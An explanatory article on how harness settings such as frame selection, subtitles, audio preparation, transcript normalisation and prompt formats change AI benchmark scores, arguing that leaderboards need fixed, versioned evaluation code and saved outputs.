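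Frame selection can push a model towards a particular answer. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked the frames that made one wrong option look most probable, the model chose that option 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.6% when they picked frames using an ordinary image-text score. To avoid this risk, they used only the yes-or-no judgement about whether a frame would help.

A score with question-aware selection measures the model and the selector together, much as a coding agent's score measures the model and its scaffold. ProbFaS also took an average of 11.5 seconds per question to choose frames, while answering from 32 frames took 2 seconds. Evenly spaced frames are the better default for comparing models, as long as there are enough of them.

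### Subtitles and sound

Subtitles can help a model almost as much as video frames do, so a score "with subtitles" measures reading comprehension as well as visual understanding. Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B on the 2,232 Video-MME questions whose videos have subtitles. It scored 63.1% with 256 small frames, 61.6% with only the transcript, and 73.1% with both.

This can hide real differences in how well systems use the pictures. Without subtitles, Dong and colleagues' own method, which mixes small and large frames, beat the 256 small frames by 2.2 points, a statistically significant difference. With subtitles, it was 1.0 point behind, a gap that could be due to chance. Transcripts also take up space. The median transcript was about 1,500 tokens, but one in ten was longer than 7,800, more than the budget for all the frames.

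On Video-MME-v2, subtitles raised GPT-5's accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. The leaderboard lists Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 56.8% to 66.1% in the same column, although Gemini received the actual audio. Audio includes information that subtitles leave out, such as tone of voice and music, but it also requires the model to recognise the words. *SleuthVLM* (2026) has since reported 77.8% on the same benchmark for a system that uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reads the subtitles as a timed transcript.

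*SleuthVLM* also tests audio captions, which describe the sound to a model in text. Captions raised accuracy from 48.9% to 58.7% over 448 questions from four benchmarks. About four-fifths of the gain came from one benchmark, WorldSense, where accuracy rose by 18.7 points on 193 questions. Accuracy on OmniVideoBench did not change.

A score reported "with audio" may be based on only part of the soundtrack. In *Learning to Reason with Compressed Context* (2026), models received frames from the whole of each Video-MME video but only the first 300 seconds of audio, which is one-twelfth of the soundtrack of an hour-long video. A question about something said near the end of such a video would then test whether the model could infer the answer from the frames.

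### Preparing a recording

A digital recording stores a sound wave as a list of numbers called samples. Music files usually have 44,100 or 48,000 samples per second, but OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and many models based on it require 16,000, so the harness has to resample the file by calculating the wave's values at the new rate. If it instead treats a recording with 48,000 samples per second as if it had 16,000, the speech plays at a third of its speed. Correct resampling to 16,000 removes all sound above 8,000 hertz. Speech remains easy to understand, but a test about birdsong or cymbals could lose information the model needs.

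Many speech models also take single-channel (mono) audio. Averaging the left and right channels keeps everyone's voice but makes it impossible to tell which side a sound came from. Keeping only the left channel could remove one of the two speakers from a phone call.

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. A simple program would split a 70-second recording into two full windows and a third with 10 seconds of speech and 20 seconds of silence (padding). A cut can fall in the middle of a word, and a model that handles each piece separately can't use the previous sentence to interpret the next. *MGM-Omni* (2025), for example, cuts its recordings into 28-second pieces and joins the transcripts afterwards.

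The Open ASR Leaderboard, which Hugging Face hosts, ranks speech recognition models separately on short and long recordings. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (*Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2025) cut the audio for the short track into segments of at most 30 seconds, with a few exceptions. On the long track, each model's own way of dividing the recording is part of the test. NVIDIA's Canary Qwen has a lower error rate than its Parakeet TDT v3 on short English recordings (5.6% versus 6.3%) but a higher one on long recordings (11.2% versus 10.7%). The two tracks mostly use different recordings, so the method of cutting is only one possible reason for the reversal.

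For question answering about audio, the harness settings also determine whether the question is typed or spoken. A typed question tests whether the model understood the recording, while a spoken one also tests whether it understood the question, and the result may depend on the voice used. If four answer options are read aloud, the model has to remember those too.

Prompt wording also affects scores. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) describes a way to measure this by keeping the recording fixed and rephrasing the questions and options. *AU-Harness* (2025), an evaluation toolkit for audio models, supplies standard prompts, but its developers warn that these can't remove the sensitivity to wording and recommend testing with several documented sets of prompts.

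### Word error rate

The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate. A program lines up the transcript with a correct reference and counts the fewest changes needed to turn one into the other:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of words missing from the transcript, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the reference. Lower scores are better, and a transcript with many extra words can score above 100%.

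Normalisation rewrites the reference transcript and the model's transcript in a standard form before the comparison. Without it, if a speaker says "the ticket costs twenty dollars" and the model correctly writes "The ticket costs $20.", a word-by-word comparison counts three errors in five words.

| Normalisation | Reference | Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | the ticket costs twenty dollars | The ticket costs $20. | 2 substitutions, 1 deletion | 3/5 = 60% |
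| Lower case, no punctuation or symbols | the ticket costs twenty dollars | the ticket costs 20 | 1 substitution, 1 deletion | 2/5 = 40% |
| Numbers and currency as well | the ticket costs $20 | the ticket costs $20 | none | 0/4 = 0% |

The reference in the last row is now one word shorter, so if the model had also transcribed "ticket" incorrectly, that error would count for 25% instead of 20%.

The Open ASR Leaderboard applies the same rules to every model. Srivastav and colleagues remove capitals and punctuation, then use a program much like Whisper's English normaliser, which converts numbers to digits, standardises spelling and deletes fillers such as "um". Developers submit a script for their model, and the maintainers run it to check it. This is much stricter than accepting each developer's own figures, and the strictness is necessary because the top models' scores are so close. In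 March 2026, the top three had average error rates of 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%.

### What normalisation can change

Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) show that number formatting alone can reverse a comparison in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*. They ran Whisper on English speeches from the European Parliament, once normally and once with a prompt that encouraged it to write numbers as words, as the reference transcripts did. Without number normalisation, the prompted version looked slightly better, with an error rate of 8.38% against 8.46%. After they normalised the numbers in both Whisper's transcripts and the references, the prompted version was clearly worse, at 8.36% against 7.87%. On Polish parliamentary speeches, normalising the numbers lowered ordinary Whisper's error rate from 15.34% to 13.32%.

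Whisper's normaliser converts numbers only in English. For other languages, including Polish, it does little more than remove capitals and punctuation, so Kacprzak and Fraś had to write their own program for Polish. A multilingual ranking that relies on Whisper's rules may favour models that happen to format numbers the way the reference transcripts do.

The English rules have faults as well. In an example from Kacprzak and Fraś, the reference is "One hundred, two, one, one." and the transcript is "100, 2, 1, 1." Whisper's normaliser deletes the commas from the reference and merges the numbers into 10211, but the transcript becomes four words, so a perfect answer has an error rate of 400%. Such cases are probably rare in most recordings, but they affect only models that write numbers in a particular way, so the errors don't cancel out when every model is scored with the same normaliser.

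Kuhn and Zimmermann's comparison covers more languages. They transcribed almost 700,000 recordings with Whisper and another open model. The average error rate was 43.4% when scored with JiWER, a common scoring library, 39.6% with Whisper's normaliser, and 35.7% with their own program, OpenWER. OpenWER also accepts differences in how writers join words, such as "setup" and "set up", which lowered the error rate by up to 20 points in some languages. The lower rate isn't necessarily more accurate, because "setup" and "set up" differ in meaning, but most people who want a transcript would not count the difference as a recognition error.

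Normalisation also hides errors that some users care about, such as those in punctuation. On 1,000 English recordings, Kuhn and Zimmermann found that Speechmatics had the lowest word error rate of ten systems, at 8.8%, compared with 11.1% for Amazon's. But Amazon's system had a punctuation error rate of 11.5%, against 21.1% for Speechmatics, so it might well be the better choice for someone who plans to publish the transcripts.

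Tests of computer-generated speech have the same problem in reverse. The harness uses a speech recogniser to transcribe the model's speech, then compares the transcript with the text the model was meant to read. If the text has "5%" and the recogniser writes "five percent", a correct reading counts as an error. *MGM-Omni* compares the transcript with both the original text and a normalised version, and keeps the lower error rate for each sample.

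### Which settings get recorded

Published results tend to include the settings that people already argue about. The Video-MME-v2 leaderboard lists the number or rate of frames for each model and separates scores with and without subtitles or audio. It has no column for frame size, although Dong and colleagues' results suggest that size can matter a great deal for reading text. *Learning to Reason with Compressed Context* is a better example to follow because it reports the frame rate, the maximum number of frames for each benchmark, the number of pixels per frame, the length of the audio and whether the models received subtitles.

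A harness's saved files may not record how video and audio inputs were prepared. In lmms-eval, the code for each model prepares the input, so a reader can't determine which frames the model received from a saved prompt and the name of a video. If the evaluator set the frame limit on the command line, a reader can recover it from a copy of the command. Otherwise, the limit is a default in that version of the model's code. The same applies to the resampling rate, the treatment of stereo and the length of audio segments.

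Evaluators can avoid this by saving each frame's timestamp and resized dimensions, along with the exact subtitle text. For audio, they can save the sample rate, the number of channels and the start and end of each segment. Speech results should also include the model's transcripts before normalisation, so that others can re-score them with a different normaliser. The Open ASR Leaderboard's evaluation scripts are public, so others can rerun its open models even without saved transcripts.

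## Do leaderboards need fixed evaluation code?

A leaderboard that ranks models only a few points apart needs to run them all with the same version of the same code. Harness settings can change which of two close models comes first, and published descriptions often omit some of those settings. When Berriche and colleagues re-ran their eight cybersecurity benchmarks with standardised settings, nine of the ten models moved three or more places on at least one benchmark.

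The argument for fixed code has four premises:

1. A ranking should reflect differences between the models.
2. Harness settings can move a score by more than the gap between neighbouring models.
3. The settings affect some models more than others, so the effect doesn't cancel out.
4. Written descriptions leave too many settings open for someone else to reproduce them.

If all four are true, two scores are comparable only when the same executable code produced them.

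### What a ranking should compare

People disagree about which differences between models should count. Biderman and colleagues mention several ways to match models for a fair comparison, including by size, training compute and running cost. The provider of a hosted model may also add personalisation, safety controls or tools, in which case the evaluator is testing a product as well as a model.

Someone choosing a product wants those extras included, while a researcher comparing training methods doesn't. But neither wants the ranking to depend on which stop string an evaluator happened to use, so both can accept the first premise. They could still disagree about whether every model should get identical settings or the ones that suit it best.

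### Small gaps between models

In the standardised run of CyberMetric, the ten models scored between 85.2% and 96.2%, with a median gap of 0.8 points between models next to each other in the ranking. A setting can easily change a score by more than that without any visible failure. In the benchmark's original pipeline, switching from greedy decoding to sampling changed the scores of the six models that had no trouble with the prompt by 0.2 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.6. Some of this change is probably chance, since the test has only 500 questions.

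Singh compared harness effects with those of quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The comparison is a ratio:

R = share of marks that change with a new harness setting ÷ average share that change with a quantized model

Replacing Qwen2.5-1.5B with one of ten quantized versions changed an average of 19.9% of the marks on 400 MMLU questions and 28.7% on 200 GSM8K questions. For five changes to the harness settings, R, which compares their effect on marks with that of quantization, ranged from 0.836 to 1.585, so a new setting changed roughly as many marks as quantization did. Anyone who compares a quantized model's score with an old published score for the original may therefore be measuring a difference between two harnesses. These results cover only one small model. Marks can also change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so a ratio near 1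 doesn't mean that the total score moved much.

### Which models moved in the cybersecurity audit

The ranking changed most on the audit's 100 computer-security questions from MMLU. Asterisks mark the models specialised for cybersecurity.

| Model | Original score | Rank | Standardised score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Nemotron* | 87% | 1 | 76% | 8 |
| RedSage-Qwen3* | 81% | 2 | 82% | 6 |
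| Foundation-Sec* | 80% | 3 | 76% | 9 |
| Llama-3.3 | 78% | 4 | 81% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 5 | 87% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 6 | 90% | 1 |
| Primus-Merged* | 66% | 7 | 74% | 10 |
| Gemma-4 | 59% | 8 | 90% | 2 |
| Qwen3.6 | 57% | 9 | 88% | 3 |
| GPT-OSS | 36% | 10 | 86% | 5 |

Specialised models take the top three places with the original settings, but general models take the top five with the standardised settings. A company choosing a model for security work could reach opposite conclusions depending on which column it reads.

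Spearman's correlation measures how similar two rankings are. If d is the number of places each model moved and n is the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the table, the squared movements total 242, so ρ is 1 − 1,452/990, or −0.47. It was 0.03 for SecEval, 0.42 for AthenaBench, 0.50 for SecBench, and between 0.64 and 0.73 for the other four benchmarks. Across all eight benchmarks, 35 of the 80 ranks changed by at least three places.

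One caveat to the −0.47 is that the "original" ranking here comes from generated answers. MMLU's official code compares option probabilities, but the interfaces for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't provide them.

A change in rank also doesn't always mean that a model's own score was wrong. On CyberMetric, RedSage-Qwen3 fell three places even though its score rose from 89.8% to 90.2%, because the standardised harness corrected the scores of models that had ranked below it. Gemma-4, which had some of the worst extraction problems, rose on all eight benchmarks and pushed other models down.

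GPT-5.4 is the only model that never moved by as many as three places, but this depends on how its failed SecEval run is treated. That run scored 0.3%, the lowest of the ten models, while its standardised run scored 82.0%, the highest. The published ranks show no change, which is possible only if the original ranking used the 81.4% from the run with the repaired token limit. If it had used 0.3%, GPT-5.4 would have risen nine places, and the correlation for SecEval would have been −0.52.

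To see whether the choice of questions could explain the changes, Berriche and colleagues redrew the questions at random 5,000 times. Each of the 35 large movements kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. But the researchers held the original ranking fixed, so the test ignores chance variation in that ranking, and they didn't measure how much the scores would vary if the models answered again. Such variation matters most for three-place moves on a 100-question test and could hardly explain Gemma-4's rise from 59% to 90%.

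A leaderboard has to fix how models produce their answers as well as how the answers are marked, because a shared marking script alone would not have prevented the changes in ranking. When the researchers applied one simple extraction rule to both the original and the standardised responses on AthenaBench, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.34. When they kept the standardised responses and replaced that rule with their GPT-5.4 judge, the rankings before and after the switch had a correlation of 0.99. Changing the responses affected the ranking more than changing the extraction method did on five of the eight benchmarks.

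*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) provides similar evidence from outside cybersecurity. It tested five small instruction-tuned models on AG News, which asks for the topic of a news story, and SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative. Moving the instruction away from the text it applied to lowered every model's accuracy on both tests, by 6.1 to 47.1 points. On SST-2, Gemma-3-4B fell from first to fourth and Llama-3.2-3B rose from last to third.

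Position may not account for all of this, because the comparison figure is an average over three other prompts, one of which included three solved examples. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change moved accuracy by at most 6.3 points, so evaluators can't assume that an effect found on one kind of task applies to another.

### What written descriptions leave out

Berriche and colleagues checked 72 settings, nine in each of their eight benchmarks. The documentation didn't define 36 of them, and for another 8 the documentation and the released files didn't agree on a single procedure. A reader with only the documentation therefore couldn't recover 44 of the settings. MMLU, the oldest benchmark, had one such gap, while RedSage-Bench, published in 2026, had eight.

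Some gaps in a benchmark's paper or code are easy to miss. AthenaBench divides errors in severity ratings by 7.7, a number given in a configuration file but not in the paper. The SECURE paper gives a temperature of 0.7, but the benchmark's developers released no code for running the models. RedSage-Bench's developers released two examples with different chat formatting, temperatures and token limits. When developers publish several versions of their code, they also need to say which one produced the scores.

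Even all nine settings wouldn't be enough to rebuild the audit's own harness, because they leave out two choices that the paper discloses in its appendix. The audit required the eight locally run models to write at least 50 tokens, to prevent empty responses, but set no minimum for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also gave Gemma-4 a context window of 4,096 tokens and Qwen3.6 one of 32,768. Biderman and colleagues write that the prompts printed in papers are often incorrect, or so tidied up for readers that they are hard to match to the code.

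Sharing the evaluation code is much easier than relying on a description of it. A description could replace the code in principle, but it would have to cover every default that might affect the result, and anyone rebuilding the harness from it would have to make no mistakes.

Scores from different evaluation code can still show large differences in ability, so the conclusion that scores are comparable "only" with identical code is too strong. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the same ranks on five of the eight benchmarks. But a broken run can also produce a large gap, as Gemma-4's did on CyberMetric, so readers can rely on a large gap between scores from different harnesses only if someone has checked the responses.

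### Common settings can handicap a model

The same settings may suit some models better than others. In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) compared diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. They gave each model 1,024 blanks and had it fill one at a time, always choosing the token it was most confident about. Dream-7B scored 44.5% on the programming test HumanEval, compared with the 57.9% its developers had published. The developers had used 512 tokens and random sampling, turned off truncation at stop strings, and cleaned up the code with a separate program before testing it.

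Such a large gap was unusual. Xue and colleagues could compare 18 scores with published ones, and the median difference was about two points. The only other gap above five points was 13.5 points, for Dream-Coder-7B on the programming test MBPP. Its developers had used a set of 378 problems instead of the 500 in the common test.

The common settings also widened the lead of the researchers' own model. Their dQwen3.5-9B scored 64.0% on HumanEval, which is 19.5 points above Dream-7B's score under the common settings but only 6.1 points above Dream-7B's published score. dQwen3.5-9B leads either way, but its lead is about three times as large under the settings its own developers chose. To their credit, they report both of Dream-7B's scores.

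Fixed code doesn't require identical settings. lm-eval can apply each model's own chat template, and a leaderboard could do the same with other settings. Developers would submit their recommended settings before seeing any test results, and the leaderboard would run each model once with those and once with settings shared by all models. Biderman and colleagues recommend using the same prompts for every model unless there is a good reason not to, never tuning prompts for only some models, and disclosing the amount of tuning.

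As with image processing, a leaderboard for choosing a product should usually base its main score on the developer's settings. For research, it is more useful to run every model with the same settings. Dream-7B's two HumanEval scores show why it helps to publish both results.

### Fixed code can preserve mistakes

If everyone used RedSage-Bench's newline stop string, they would all get a score of 0.0% for Qwen3.6. The score would be reproducible, but it would not measure the model's knowledge of cybersecurity.

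Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar fault in their own harness. It marked an answer correct only if the response, or its last line, began with the right letter. When a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, five models appeared to score between 9.8% and 19.8%, compared with 70.5% to 89.7% on other prompts. Changing only the scoring rule recovered most of the lost accuracy.

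A close comparison therefore requires the same code. The code also has to be public, so that outsiders can find its faults, and its maintainers have to be willing to change it. lm-eval's developers give each task a version number, which they raise whenever an edit affects scoring. Readers can then see that two scores came from different versions, although the number alone doesn't show how much the edit changed the scores.

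Reference answers need versions too. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated checker with search access examined 998 of them and confirmed 238 errors. Because the researchers had picked out suspicious questions, these figures don't give an error rate for the benchmarks as a whole. In cybersecurity, an answer can also become outdated when an official database changes.

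Changing the prompt means running every model again, and for some models that's no longer possible. OpenAI withdrew its code-davinci-002 model in January 2024, and Biderman and colleagues say this made at least hundreds of studies impossible to reproduce. When old models can't be rerun, it is better to close the old ranking and start a new one than to mix scores from both versions of the prompt.

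### Hidden settings and training for the test

Fixed evaluation code can't control how a provider runs a hosted model. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran on Microsoft's Azure service with content filters turned off, so that the service wouldn't block questions about attacks. A customer with the usual filters might get a lower score from the same code. Since providers can also change their systems, a leaderboard should treat the result as a score for a particular service on a particular date.

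Public code also makes it easier for developers to train for the test. In Singh's GSM8K test, lm-eval's strict filter rejected many correct answers, so a developer could have gained about 45 points by teaching the model the accepted answer format, without improving its arithmetic.

Keeping the code secret is a poor solution, because developers may guess the expected format anyway and outsiders can't check the code for bugs. If the extraction rule accepts answers in varied formats, developers gain less from training on the expected one. A leaderboard can keep some questions private to stop developers from training on the answers, and still publish all the code.

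### One score or a range

An alternative to using a single fixed prompt is to test each model with several. The BigScience Workshop, a research collaboration, adapted lm-eval to run many prompts for the same task, and most of its papers reported the distribution of scores. Biderman and colleagues note that few others have adopted this practice.

Reporting a range of scores can show how much a model's accuracy depends on the prompt, which a single score can't. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the difference between each model's best and worst accuracy over four prompts. On SST-2, it was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini and 50.0 for Mistral-7B, which is almost twice as large. Someone who can't control how users phrase their requests would have good reason to prefer Phi-4-mini. Across ten models, size was a poor guide to this stability. The correlations on the five benchmarks ranged from −0.24 to 0.47,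 and none was statistically significant.

Score ranges across prompts need fixed code as much as single scores do. Adding a prompt can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but never narrow it, so two ranges are comparable only if they cover the same prompts. A very low score may also come from an extractor that can't parse one of the formats. A leaderboard could rank models by their average over a fixed set of prompts and show the range beside it, but five prompts would take about five times as much compute as one.

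### Current practice

The Open LLM Leaderboard came close to having fixed evaluation code. Hugging Face launched it in 2023 and ran the submitted models itself with lm-eval. Because the code was public, users could trace faults such as the colon that cut off GSM8K answers. Fixed code still required a lot of work, as Hugging Face had to withdraw DROP, add chat templates and re-score the maths results. When it retired the leaderboard in March 2025, it considered the tests increasingly obsolete.

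Artificial Analysis also runs the tests itself, so its rankings don't depend on developers' figures. Its methodology page gives settings such as the number of runs per test. This is much better than an unexplained score, but outsiders who have only the page must still rebuild the harness from a description.

Developers' own tables are harder to compare because their set-ups can differ, as they did for the four rival models in *dQwen3.5*. LLaDA's developers filled 1,024 positions one at a time. Dream's used 512 tokens with random sampling, Dream-Coder's used 512 tokens with no solved examples, and CoDA's used up to 768 tokens. Xue and colleagues reran all the models for their main comparison to avoid mixing these results.

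A newer approach is to have different evaluators run the tests but record the results in a shared format. EveryEvalEver, introduced in 2026, provides such a format and a community collection of results. Berriche and colleagues published their results there, using software that exports the average scores and pipeline settings but not the content of individual questions. Readers can use such a record to check whether two scores came from matching settings, but to re-mark the answers they would need the raw responses, which are in the audit's own repository.

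### The 2024 recommendations and what followed

In 2024, Biderman and colleagues made five recommendations to evaluators:

- Share the exact prompts and code, including the specific version.
- Avoid copying scores from other implementations, and clearly label any that are copied.
- Publish the models' outputs.
- Read a small batch of outputs before starting a large run.
- Report uncertainty, with several random seeds if possible.

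Adoption of the recommendations has been uneven. Of the eight benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, six had a usable prompt, six had usable scoring code, five had usable code for running the models, and only two had usable parameters. Some of these benchmarks predate the recommendations, but the newest ones still have gaps.

Few evaluators seem to publish outputs when they claim that a compressed model is as good as the original. Singh examined 16 such claims from research papers, model pages and software vendors' documentation. None came with per-question results for the tasks in the claim, although three came with them for other tasks. None of the evaluators stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. The sample is too small and specialised to represent the field.

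lm-eval makes some of the recommendations easy to follow, and even has an option to run only a few questions first. The harder habits to change are outside the software, such as copying a rival's score from its developers' announcement.

Later proposals are more specific. Singh asks anyone claiming that two models are equivalent to state a margin, run a paired test against it, report how many individual marks changed, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release the per-question results. Berriche and colleagues propose a "pipeline card" for each task, readable by both people and software. Each task needs its own card because tasks in the same benchmark may use different prompts and scoring rules.

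### A minimum record for rerunning a score

The example below combines a task description with a record of one run of an open model on GSM8K. The words in capitals are placeholders for the evaluator to fill in.

```yaml
task:
  dataset: gsm8k, test split, REVISION
  questions: 1319, none excluded
  task_version: VERSION
code:
  harness: lm-eval 0.4.12, COMMIT
  command: FULL COMMAND
  task_file: ATTACHED FILE
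model:
  weights: Qwen/Qwen3-8B, REVISION
  tokenizer: REVISION
prompt:
  chat_template: ATTACHED FILE
  system_message: none
  solved_examples: 5, separate turns, LIST
  thinking: off
inference:
  engine: vLLM, VERSION
  hardware: GPU TYPE AND NUMBER
  precision: bfloat16
  context_window: 32768
  decoding: greedy, repetition penalty 1.0
  token_limit: 2048
  minimum_tokens: 0
  stop_strings: none
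  end_tokens: LIST
  runs: 1
marking:
  extractor: flexible filter
  unreadable_answers: count as wrong
  aggregation: mean over all questions
results:
  score: NUMBER
  standard_error: NUMBER
  unreadable: NUMBER
  reached_token_limit: NUMBER
  responses: ATTACHED FILE
```

The response file should have one entry per question, with the prompt's token IDs, the full response, the reason generation stopped, the extracted answer and the mark. For a hosted model, the provider's exact model name, the dates and the interface version replace the details of the weights and hardware. Runs with images, video or audio also need a record of how the harness prepared each file. If a language model marks the answers, its version, prompt and settings belong under `marking`.

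Saved responses let someone check a score but not necessarily reproduce it. Singh had the same problem after using AI agents to collect the 16 claims. The agents' output and the identity of each source are on record, but the model version, prompts and settings are not, so other people can check the data but can't repeat the collection.

Before publishing a score, an evaluator can ask a colleague who wasn't involved to rerun 50 questions from the record on a different machine. They should first compare the prompts' token IDs. If those match but the marks differ a lot, the record is still missing something, probably an inference or marking setting.
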